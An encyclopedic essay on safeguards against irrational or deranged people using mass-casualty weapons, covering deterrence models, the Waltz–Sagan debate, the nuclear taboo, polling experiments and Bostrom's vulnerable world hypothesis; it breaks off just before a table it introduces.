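# Preventing Irrational or Deranged People from Using Mass-Casualty Capabilities: The Arguments and the Proposed Safeguards

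## Who holds mass-casualty capabilities, and what "irrational" means

A mass-casualty capability is any means by which one person or a small group could kill very many people. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, but biological and chemical weapons also count. Strategists, psychiatrists, lawyers and philosophers have each asked how to keep irrational or deranged people from using such capabilities, but they have worked mostly separately and do not all mean the same thing by "irrational".

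"Very many" has no agreed minimum. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the threshold for what he calls civilisational devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Most existing safeguards address far smaller events, down to a single attack that kills thousands. The means to cause harm on either scale already exist. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual estimate from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on ballistic missiles at high alert.

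A warhead causes harm only when someone uses it. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) calls the pairing of person and weapon the "agent-tool coupling" and criticizes writers on catastrophe for having studied the tools and neglected the agents. Torres imagines one planet with many species-killing technologies and a peaceful population, and another with a single such technology and a warlike population. The second planet is more dangerous, but someone who counted only weapons would choose the first.

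### Leaders, insiders and outsiders

Heads of state and government hold these weapons by lawful command. The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch and needs no one else's consent. Nick Wilson, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, calls this arrangement "nuclear monarchy". Unlike every other holder, a leader has no superior who can quietly take the access away. The officers who receive a launch order may also be unable to tell whether it came from a deranged president or a sane one.

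Insiders are people with authorised access who do not have the final say: launch officers, laboratory scientists, pilots. *Cyber Insider Threat* (2024), from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to facilities, activities or sensitive information who *could* commit or assist a malicious act. Because the definition depends on access, it includes loyal employees. In *NC3 Insider Threats* (2019), a paper on nuclear command and communication systems, the psychiatrist Ron Schouten sorts malicious insiders into three overlapping groups. Some act for a state or an organisation, some act alone for an ideology, and some have private reasons that may involve mental illness, alcohol or drugs, or a disturbed personality.

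Most insider crime has more ordinary motives. Schouten cites a 1990 report for the US Department of Energy on 62 insider crimes in other industries, in which money motivated 68 per cent of those who acted alone and larger shares of those who conspired. Emotional disturbance, including anger at the employer, accounted for most of the others who acted alone. These crimes are an imperfect guide to someone who wants to kill many people, and motives also change over time. Among Americans who spied, the share who did it for money alone fell from 74 per cent in the 1980s to 7 per cent between 1990 and 2007. Bruce Ivins, the army anthrax researcher whom US investigators blamed for the letters that killed five people in 2001, may have wanted professional standing, attention to the biological threat, money from a vaccine patent, or some mixture of these, but nobody has established which. Schouten adds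 that careless insiders are probably more common at nuclear sites than malicious ones and could do as much harm, though preventing accidents requires different measures.

Outsiders have neither command nor access, so they would have to acquire the means. Bostrom notes that no non-state group is known to have ever possessed a nuclear weapon, because the material is so hard to produce. He worries more about biology, where cheap tools might one day let a person with basic training kill millions. Outsiders can also gain inside access, since a terrorist group can place a member in a facility or recruit someone already there. Schouten cites the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who found that insiders carried out every known theft of nuclear material, alone or with outside help.

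### How deterrence works

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a cost that outweighs its benefit to the actor. Schaub (2009) describes it as a comparison between two expected values, each of them a sum over the possible outcomes of a course of action. The threat succeeds when defiance comes out worth less than compliance. In a simplified form, suppose an attacker values the attack at *b*, puts a probability *p* on a retaliation that would cost *c*, and values staying quiet at *s*. The attacker holds back if

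*b* − *pc* < *s*.

A threat of punishment raises *pc*, while a threat of denial lowers *b* by convincing the attacker that the attack will gain little or nothing.

All this assumes a person who makes the comparison and can act on the result. In *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, the strategist Keith Payne (2026) argues that an opponent needs the "space" to stand down, meaning they must be pragmatic enough and feel free enough to do so. Without that space, he argues, a better threat does not help.

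### Four meanings of "irrational"

For the purpose of preventing mass killing, an irrational actor is someone whom threats and self-interest do not reliably restrain. At least four conditions fit that definition, and each weakens that restraint in a different way. Airliners can kill fewer people than most mass-casualty capabilities, but two of the examples below involve them because investigators have documented pilots' breakdowns in detail and there is no nuclear equivalent to study.

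**Temporary impairment.** CBS News recounts that on the evening of 11 October 1973, with US–Soviet tension at a peak over the Arab–Israeli war, the British prime minister's office asked for a call with President Richard Nixon. The State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation* records Secretary of State Henry Kissinger telling his deputy: "When I talked to the President he was loaded." They decided to tell London that Nixon would be available in the morning. Their exchange doesn't mention any nuclear decision. But a drunk or exhausted leader may be unable to weigh the consequences of a threat that they could weigh perfectly well the next day. Because this kind of impairment lasts only hours, delaying a decision is often enough to restore deterrence.

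Illness can impair a leader for months. Wilson and his colleagues at the University of Otago reviewed biographical evidence on 51 dead leaders of nuclear-armed states. Eight had died of chronic disease in office. Another 15 had left office with confirmed or possible health problems that probably hastened their departure, and Wilson thinks these problems probably worsened the performance of all 15. Menachem Begin of Israel spent his last year as leader isolated at home with severe depression. Biographies are rough evidence, and a leader who was ill in office was not necessarily unfit at the moment of a crisis. But several governments lied about their leaders' health at the time, so the true number may be higher.

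**Delusion.** On 9 February 1982 Seiji Katagiri, a Japan Air Lines captain, crashed his aircraft into Tokyo Bay just short of the runway, killing 24 people. His first officer later testified that Katagiri had talked during the flight of dying rather than letting an "enemy" capture and kill him. A deluded person may weigh consequences carefully but base the reasoning on false beliefs. If Katagiri believed what he said, then staying quiet, the *s* of the inequality, meant a brutal death, and no real-world penalty could make the crash look worse than that. Someone who threatens a deluded person also can't know how that person will interpret the threat.

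Bad information can have the same effect on a mentally healthy leader. Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons researcher at SIPRI, warns that leaders in increasingly authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data during a nuclear crisis. If subordinates falsely report an attack, a ruler could reason soundly and still make a disastrous decision.

**Indifference to one's own survival.** On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner flew it into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentional Acts* quotes the French investigators' conclusion that he had "decided to commit suicide". Punishment cannot deter such a person, since the heaviest penalty available is the death he is seeking. Threats to family, reputation or country might still deter him, but if they don't, the only option left is denial.

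The Germanwings case also shows how the categories overlap. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211*, by the French investigation agency BEA, concluded that the co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, and a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. It is impossible to say with confidence whether he was deluded, suicidal or both on the day.

**A coherent but destructive goal.** The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo expected a third world war that its own members would survive. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and sickening up to 5,000. Torres describes the attack as an attempt to start the apocalypse. Rationality in the narrow sense concerns how people pursue their goals, so it places no limit on what those goals are. A group like Aum can plan for years, keep secrets and respond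 to obstacles. Deterrence fails because the group counts the threatened catastrophe as a benefit.

Aum's members did not wish to die, and the Germanwings co-pilot is not known to have wished for the end of the world. In an earlier work, Torres distinguishes these wishes as "suicidal" and "omnicidal", and found no notable group that had combined them. Most terrorists have neither wish. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) points out that nationalists and revolutionaries need a surviving population to rule or liberate. But real groups are harder to classify than the distinction suggests. The earlier work lists the Islamic State among movements that have advocated something close to omnicide, while *Who would destroy the world?*, published four months later, describes it as a group whose territorial aims would hold it back.

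Some people who cannot be deterred by threats are not irrational in any of these ways. Payne lists leaders who defied lethal threats out of faith, ideology, national honour or personal motives, from the islanders of Melos in 416 BC to Saddam Hussein in 1991. He adds the extreme case of Adolf Hitler in the bunker in 1945, whose decisions seemed intended to help destroy the society he ruled. Payne calls it dangerous to assume that every rational opponent can be deterred. He interprets these cases with hindsight, and he uses the variety of opponents to argue for a larger and more diverse US arsenal, which would be of little use against a leader whom no threat can deter. His narrower point that a government needs some other plan for such people still holds.

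### Illness, insanity and dangerousness

"Deranged" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to mental illness, insanity or dangerousness. Mental illness is a clinician's diagnosis of a person's present condition. Insanity, in criminal law, is a judgement that a person was not responsible for a particular past act because of their state of mind at the time. Dangerousness is a prediction of what a person will do next, which may be right or wrong whatever the diagnosis. Most people with a mental illness are not violent, and an apocalyptic believer with no mental illness may be extremely dangerous.

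Katagiri's case illustrates the first two. According to The Press' *Pilot decision* (1982), a brief newspaper report, psychiatrists diagnosed him as having had schizophrenia when he crashed the aircraft. The Japanese authorities then made a decision about his responsibility, declining to prosecute because doctors had concluded that he was "not of sound mind" at the time. Neither finding settled whether he would be dangerous in later years.

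American courts have had to distinguish the three explicitly. Louisiana wanted to keep Terry Foucha in a mental institution after a court had acquitted him on grounds of insanity. The state accepted that he was no longer mentally ill but argued that he might still be dangerous. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this violated his right to due process, because a state may hold such a person only as long as he is both ill and dangerous. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but stressed that it covered only Louisiana's scheme, which allowed the indefinite confinement of "sane insanity acquittees". "Sane" describes Foucha's condition at the time of the case, and "insanity" his state of mind at the time of his offence. The ruling is an obstacle for anyone who wants to detain people before they do harm, since a forecast of danger was not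 enough on its own.

### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act before a person obtains the means, at the moment of decision, or after an attack has begun. Bostrom gives two examples of early safeguards from biology. One is background checks on laboratory staff, and the other is having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers need not own the machines. An equivalent safeguard for political leaders would have to apply before they take office, and Wilson at the University of Otago suggests medical and psychological assessments both then and during the term. His other proposals apply at the moment of decision, and include requiring several people to authorise any launch and taking weapons off high alert to allow more time. Once an attack is under way, the remaining options are to intercept it or limit the deaths, for instance through missile defence or early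 detection and treatment of an outbreak.

These measures work better against some of the four kinds of irrationality than others. A night's delay may be enough to stop a drunk president, but it would not stop a sect that has prepared for years. Giving a second officer a veto protects against one officer's delusion, but not against a faith that both officers share.

Many strategists hold that the people who control mass-casualty weapons restrain themselves because they want to survive and keep what they have. Bostrom replies that even a small "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves, could do so once the means become easy to get. Advocates of access control would keep dangerous materials, equipment and knowledge away from nearly everyone. Others accept that somebody must hold the weapons and want to ensure that nobody can use them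 alone. Specialists in threat assessment try to identify dangerous people early and intervene. The most ambitious proposals are to monitor everyone, strengthen world governance, or build defences good enough to make an attack fail.

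## The case that those who hold such weapons restrain themselves

Stalin, Mao and Kim Jong Il all commanded nuclear weapons, but no one has used one in war since August 1945. One explanation is that the weapons make their owners careful, whatever their character. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981).

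### Waltz: fear of losing everything

Waltz argues that leaders considering a conventional war can hope to win, and that if they lose, the losses come late and are limited. Britain and France, for example, blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory. A leader who faces nuclear weapons has to wonder about surviving at all. He doesn't need good estimates of the damage, because it makes little practical difference whether he would lose two cities or ten. Waltz therefore concludes that even a leader who cannot follow an intricate calculation will hold back if he is "sensitive to costs".

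Waltz considers two rulers whom many Westerners at the time called irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed that Britain might send troops. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya exchanged air raids with Egypt in July 1977 but kept the fighting small and accepted mediation. Waltz concludes that both men held back when their own power was at stake, because rulers want a country they can go on ruling. Attacking a country without nuclear weapons is also risky, since the attacker cannot know how other nuclear powers will react. Waltz thinks generals may be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what happens after the first city is hit.

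Amin is an awkward example for Waltz because his army invaded Tanzania in 1978, and Tanzania counter-attacked and drove him from power the next year. Waltz could answer that Tanzania had no bomb, and that he expects leaders to miscalculate in conventional wars. He would probably find it harder to account for a ruler who is going to lose his country whatever he does, like Hitler in the bunker. Another difficulty is that a deluded or drunk leader may care about the consequences of his actions but fail to see them.

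Waltz called the use of nuclear weapons unlikely but "always possible", and wrote that if a weak state did use them, "the world will not end". His argument was about peace among states, above all the great powers, so a leader who destroyed one city in a neighbouring country would not refute it. The safeguards in this field are meant to prevent such an attack as well.

### Sagan: organisations that do not share the leader's caution

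Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied to Waltz in their joint book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003). Other critics had argued that some leaders lack the intelligence or emotional stability that deterrence needs. Sagan argues that deterrence can also fail under sane leaders, because large organisations handle the weapons, and organisations have fixed routines, narrow goals and internal rivalries. Deterrence requires these organisations not to start a preventive war while a rival is still building its arsenal, to keep enough weapons safe from surprise attack to hit back, and to prevent accidental or unauthorised launches.

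Sagan draws most of his evidence from the United States, where strong civilian control should make such failures least likely. In September 1950 President Truman dismissed Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, for advocating preventive nuclear war to the press. Other generals continued to favour it in private. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that if the country waited, it would entrust its survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians".

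The armed forces were also slow to protect their own weapons. In the mid-1950s, Strategic Air Command's plan for a crisis was to send its bombers to overseas bases that a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed. It changed the plan only after civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation took their case to its superiors. The navy's leaders resisted the submarine missiles that later became the least vulnerable part of the arsenal.

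Sagan grants that none of this shows that the United States came close to launching a preventive war. Truman and Eisenhower both refused to start one, and Eisenhower's reasoning was similar to Waltz's. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left a region of starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok. But several of his generals, considering the same weapons and the same enemy, reached the opposite conclusion. The caution depended on who held which office, and Sagan expects less of it where soldiers govern, as they have for more than half of Pakistan's history.

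### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation does not explain every case of restraint. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, and it later fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) argues that a taboo had developed that made most uses of the weapons "practically unthinkable". She defines a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition on behaviour that people regard as dangerous, backed in this case by widespread revulsion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, summarises her account of its origins in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* In that account, grassroots movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations stigmatised the bomb, and the eventual stalemate between the superpowers helped the stigma to last.

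If a taboo helps prevent the use of these weapons, restraint does not depend entirely on calculation. The taboo might hold back a leader who no longer fears death, or the advisers and officers around him. It would not stop someone like the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, who wanted a catastrophe, and nobody knows how well a learned inhibition survives psychosis.

Taboo and fear are also hard to tell apart from outside. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, by Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites President Trump's remark to the UN General Assembly that "we just can't ever use them" as a sign of the taboo. But the reason Trump gave in his next sentence was that the world might end. Waltz would have expected the same words from a leader with no moral feeling about the weapons.

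### Two hard cases: Mao and Castro

In Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. He added that the survivors would live in a world without imperialism and that the population would recover in time. If he meant this literally, he had considered deaths on that scale and accepted them.

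China had no nuclear weapons when Mao gave the speech. It first tested one in October 1964, and on the same day promised never to be the first to use them. Mao's government then kept its arsenal small. In 1969, after border fighting with Soviet troops and hints of a Soviet nuclear attack, it agreed to talks. Mao's conduct fits Waltz's prediction that radical governments become careful once they have something to lose. The speech may have been a tactic, since a country without the bomb is harder to blackmail if its leader seems unafraid.

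Foreign governments had to guess how Mao would act with nuclear weapons. According to Sagan, US State Department officials in the early 1960s judged that China would stay weak and cautious even with a bomb. They were right about Mao. At the time, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought an attack on China's nuclear sites was feasible and recommended considering the use of nuclear weapons in it. The US government sounded out the Soviet Union about joining the attack or standing aside, and dropped the idea partly because the Soviets refused.

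Fidel Castro's case gives Waltz less support. On the night of 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Castro went to the Soviet embassy in Havana and drafted a letter to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He expected an American attack within one to three days. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and the invasion would be the moment to eliminate that danger for good.

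Khrushchev read this as a proposal for a first strike. He answered on 30 October that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear war in which Cuba would have burned. Castro replied that he had meant a response to an invasion, not an unprovoked attack, and that Cubans had been ready to die. Thirty years later, at a conference in Havana, he said he would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons knowing that his country would disappear.

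Castro was neither deluded nor drunk. He thought that an invasion would destroy Cuba anyway, and threats do little to deter a ruler who believes that. The crisis did not become a nuclear war because President Kennedy did not invade, Khrushchev wanted a settlement, and the warheads on the island were under Soviet command. Castro still hoped to keep the shorter-range nuclear weapons that the Americans had not noticed. In November the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan refused, citing a nonexistent Soviet law against transferring them. The case is therefore better evidence for denying leaders such weapons than for relying on their restraint.

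### Would the public object?

Fear of a public outcry might restrain a democratic leader from using nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested whether Americans would object. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In the story, Iran attacks a US warship, Congress declares war, and more than 10,000 Americans die. The president can march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Different groups of respondents read about different kinds of bombing.

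*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to a ground war. When conventional bombing would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred it to the ground war. The 11-point gap is a rough measure of aversion to nuclear weapons as such. A nuclear strike that would kill 2 million was less popular than the ground war, but about 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

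Another group could also choose a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports that 41.1 per cent took the deal, but 40.3 per cent wanted the nuclear strike even with that alternative. Preble sees this as a sign of a hunger for vengeance.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery objected that the other versions forced people to pick one of two bad options. In their replication, which UMass Amherst describes, they let respondents answer in their own words, and most rejected both options in favour of negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Respondents asked to think about law and ethics first were also much less likely to approve of striking the city. These results are good evidence that the 2015 figures overstate Americans'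 spontaneous support for such a strike. They are weaker evidence of how Americans would respond in a real crisis, when the president sets the options and may not mention the law.

A much larger version of the experiment also found less support for a nuclear strike. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave the Iran story to 2,957 American adults in 2024 and varied the number of US troops who would die in the ground war. About 70 per cent of all preferences were for continuing the ground war. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians was 13.8 per cent when the story gave no figure for American deaths and 50 per cent when the figure was 40,000. The respondents were paid volunteers on an online panel, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the drop in support since 2015 may reflect who answered.

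Two of their other results matter more for the question of who can be trusted. Personality made a great difference. Respondents with the most punitive attitudes, on subjects such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those with the least, and over 40 per cent of the most punitive group would have used one to save 100 soldiers. The options offered also mattered. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent once they could pick a "smaller" one that would kill 100,000. An adviser could unintentionally sway a mentally healthy leader in the same way through the choice of options presented.

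There is some evidence that the public holds a real taboo against using nuclear weapons. For *Too brutal for war* (2026), Allison, Herzog and Sukin asked 1,046 Americans to judge military strikes with randomly varied features. When casualties and effectiveness were held constant, respondents rated nuclear weapons lowest of the six types, below chemical and biological ones. But casualties influenced their judgments more than weapon type did, which suggests that people would accept nuclear use if it saved enough lives. Practical arguments also lowered support more durably than legal or moral ones in a 2025 study by Sagan and Valentino, described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. Warnings about setting a precedent for other countries held up against counter-arguments, while legal and moral appeals had much smaller effects.

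None of these respondents commands a nuclear weapon, but public opinion does influence some of the people who advise on such decisions. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) asked British members of parliament and US and British officials to imagine advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack on their troops. Those who read that the public strongly favoured a nuclear response were more willing to support one. When the scenario was retaliation for a North Korean nuclear attack, the polls swayed only the British officials. An angry public could therefore push a government towards first use as easily as hold it back. The Iranian scenario is also no longer remote, since by November 2026 the journalist Howard Altman had written an article about the idea, *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?*, although he called it absurd.

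### Seeming mad on purpose

If everyone knows that a nuclear war would ruin both sides, a threat to start one is hard to believe. A leader who seems a little mad may make it believable. H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, recalled in his memoir *The Ends of Power* (1978) that Nixon called this the "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war.

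Nixon tried it in October 1969. Over more than two weeks, the US armed forces raised their nuclear readiness in ways that Soviet intelligence would notice but the public would not, and near the end B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over the Arctic. Nixon hoped that an alarmed Soviet Union would press Hanoi to make concessions, but Hanoi made none.

The Soviet leaders may not have connected the alert with Vietnam. They had been considering an attack on China that year, and Sagan lists an American nuclear alert among the reasons they did not approve it. If that was Nixon's alert, it affected Soviet plans for China rather than the war Nixon meant to influence.

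A simple model shows why the tactic is unreliable. Suppose the target of a threat believes that defiance will bring an attack with probability *q*, that conceding will bring one anyway with probability *r*, that an attack would do harm *h*, and that the concession itself costs *k*. Conceding is worthwhile only if

*k* < (*q* − *r*)*h*.

Seeming mad helps a leader coerce a target, because the leader seems more likely to carry out a threat if the target refuses. But if the leader seems mad about everything, an attack also seems more likely even if the target complies, so the target gains nothing by giving way.

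The political scientist Roseanne McManus makes essentially this argument in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). She separates leaders who seem to have extreme aims from those who seem unable to reason, and madness about one issue from madness as a general trait. She argues that the most useful reputation is for an extreme attachment to one issue, because the other side can then believe that a concession will settle the matter. Consistent with this, Britain and France gave way to Hitler over the Sudetenland in 1938, when he appeared obsessed with bringing Germans into the Reich, but stopped conceding after he occupied Prague the following March.

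McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) compares leaders' reputations for madness, measured from news reports between 1986 and 2010, with the results of international disputes. Such a reputation made it harder to deter challenges in general. During a crisis, it sometimes hurt and, under certain conditions, helped. News reports are an imperfect guide to what rival governments believed, and leaders who get called mad differ from others in many ways. Still, the findings offer little support for the idea that a leader benefits from seeming deranged all the time.

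Pretending to be mad also makes it harder for others to recognise a leader who really is deranged, because a good performance and a real breakdown can produce the same speeches, threats and alerts. In 1969 Nixon was pretending to be out of control, and four years later Kissinger privately told his deputy that the president was drunk. An observer in Moscow had no reliable way to tell the pretence from the real impairment. A government that mistook a bluff for madness could be provoked into a pre-emptive attack, while one that made the opposite mistake would ignore a real warning.

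People close to the leader have better evidence of whether he is sane, but they can be fooled too. Nixon did not tell the commanders who carried out the 1969 alert what it was for. Staff who know that their leader likes to pretend to be mad can also explain away real symptoms as part of the act. And the leader cannot prove his sanity to many people without revealing the bluff.

### What non-use since 1945 can show

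The record is good evidence against the view that any dictator or fanatic who gets the bomb will soon use it. It is much weaker evidence about rare individuals. Suppose, generously, that a hundred leaders had each faced one serious temptation to use nuclear weapons, and that each had independently had a 3 per cent chance of giving in. The probability that all of them would have held back is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A clean record from a hundred real tests therefore could not confidently exclude a risk of nearly 3 per cent per leader. Most leaders never faced such a test, and a clean record from only ten could not confidently exclude a risk of about 26 per cent each.

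Luck makes the record even harder to interpret. On 27 October 1962, US destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. By some accounts, its captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Those who trust restraint can count this as a success because a man with access to the weapon was talked out of using it, but the frightened captain might have fired if Arkhipov had been on another boat. Sagan compares the Cold War to walking across thin ice, which is not safe just because two countries did it once.

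Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on a nuclear policy blog, calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Anyone designing safeguards also has to be right every time. The leaders in the record had risen through parties, armies or elections, and most had a state they wanted to keep. Private individuals have not been through that selection and have no country to lose, so confidence in their restraint has to rest on something else, such as the claim that people with the necessary skills rarely want to commit mass murder.

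## The case that one unrestrained person is enough

So far, almost no private individuals have been able to obtain a mass-casualty weapon, so the world has not had to rely on their restraint. Some scientists and philosophers expect that to change. They argue that once enough people have the means, the public will not be safe even if nearly all of them are decent or cautious, because a single exception can cause mass casualties.

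### From rare materials to common knowledge

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He pointed out that nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical programmes usually required large operations. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". An organism or tiny machine that copies itself can also keep spreading after its release, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Companies were developing the new technologies for sale, while governments had kept most of the older ones in their own laboratories.

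Joy's example of a dangerous individual was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. Joy was assuming that Kaczynski would have used a plague if he had known how to make one, which nobody can check.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees imagined a doomsday machine that millions of people could each set off independently, so that one person's irrationality, or even one person's mistake, could destroy everyone. Later writers took up the image. In a 2006 lecture, according to Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006), Rees said that a global village would have "global village idiots" and that "just one could be too many". He was thinking less of religious fundamentalists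 than of people with the mentality of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses.

In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) is very worried about biotechnology because he expects that millions of people will one day be able to misuse it, whereas a hydrogen bomb is hard to build in secret. He doubts that extremists with definite political aims would release a pathogen, since they could not predict the results. His "worst nightmare" is an environmental fanatic who thinks the planet has a few billion people too many and doesn't mind the unpredictability.

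Rees also thinks that nobody could enforce biotechnology regulations worldwide, any more than they can enforce drug laws. The comparison is imperfect, because millions of people want to buy drugs and very few want a plague. But stopping 99 per cent of violations, which would be a great success for a drug law, might not be enough for biotechnology, because a single missed pathogen could kill millions.

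### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Bostrom develops the same worry through a thought experiment. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that anyone could then have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, without scarce nuclear material. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed every physics department, some of the students it shut out would have worked out the reason. Confiscating the materials would have been no easier, because broken glass is everywhere and civilisation needs metal. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity, under a government that executes people on the spot for possessing forbidden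 materials.

From this story he builds his definitions. The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for a world order like the present one, and it has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
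- People's motives vary widely. Many actors are largely self-interested, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

A "Type-1 vulnerability" exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the "apocalyptic residual" (people who would act to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it) is extremely likely to devastate civilisation.

A technology that is hard to use can threaten civilisation as much as an easy one if each use does more damage. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. One person or group is therefore enough to destroy civilisation only if a single attack could do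 it. In the original "easy nukes" story, nobody could destroy civilisation alone, and the disaster comes from hundreds of people who each destroy a city.

Bostrom expects those hundreds to exist because he assumes that a randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to use such a weapon, out of hatred, nihilism, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. This list is broader than the apocalyptic residual, since it includes people who might be stopped by ordinary means. The threat of punishment may deter an extortionist, who wants to live to spend the money, and a curious student might be talked out of it. Ordinary deterrence would therefore reduce the number of attackers in his scenario, but it would do little to stop the deluded and the vengeful.

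Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. He does not claim to have shown that such technology is coming, and he treats the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Who would press the button?

Torres asks what sort of person would press a doomsday button if every citizen had one, and lists five kinds of agent: superintelligent machines, "idiosyncratic actors" with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists, and rogue states. Torres considers states unlikely to cause human extinction deliberately, because they want to survive. Torres is particularly worried about idiosyncratic actors because they are probably the most numerous.

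Torres gives Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, as examples of such actors, and thinks they would plausibly have pressed the button. Another example is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who armoured a bulldozer after a long zoning dispute and demolished buildings in his town in 2004, believing that God had asked him to. He killed only himself, and Torres uses him as a model of someone who might attack civilisation without meaning to kill. Torres's example of an ecoterrorist is James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children. Torres thinks Lee would probably have sterilised everyone if he could.

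In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres adds a type of person who has hardly appeared in the history of violence: the negative utilitarian, who believes the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart noticed in 1958 that some versions of this view seem to recommend painlessly killing everyone. A person who acted on that recommendation would be calm, principled and, in the narrow sense, rational.

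People with the same one of these motives can have different goals, so *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) also classifies agents by their goal, which may be to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or to cause extinction. The first goal matters most for preventing mass-casualty attacks. Someone who wants a million deaths doesn't need to be suicidal or to hate all of humanity, so there are more possible attackers than people who would end the world.

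The button is a good test of what people wish for, but it doesn't reliably predict what they would do, because pressing it takes a second, requires no skill, and gives nobody else a chance to notice. At Columbine, Harris and Klebold had to build their bombs, and the large ones that might have killed hundreds failed to explode.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that *N* people have the means to carry out an attack and that each does so in a given year with probability *p*. If they all decide independently, like the hundred leaders in the earlier example, everyone refrains with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one attack is

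1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

When *p* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*pN*), where *pN* is the average number of attacks per year. In the table, *p* is one in ten million, a figure chosen only for illustration.

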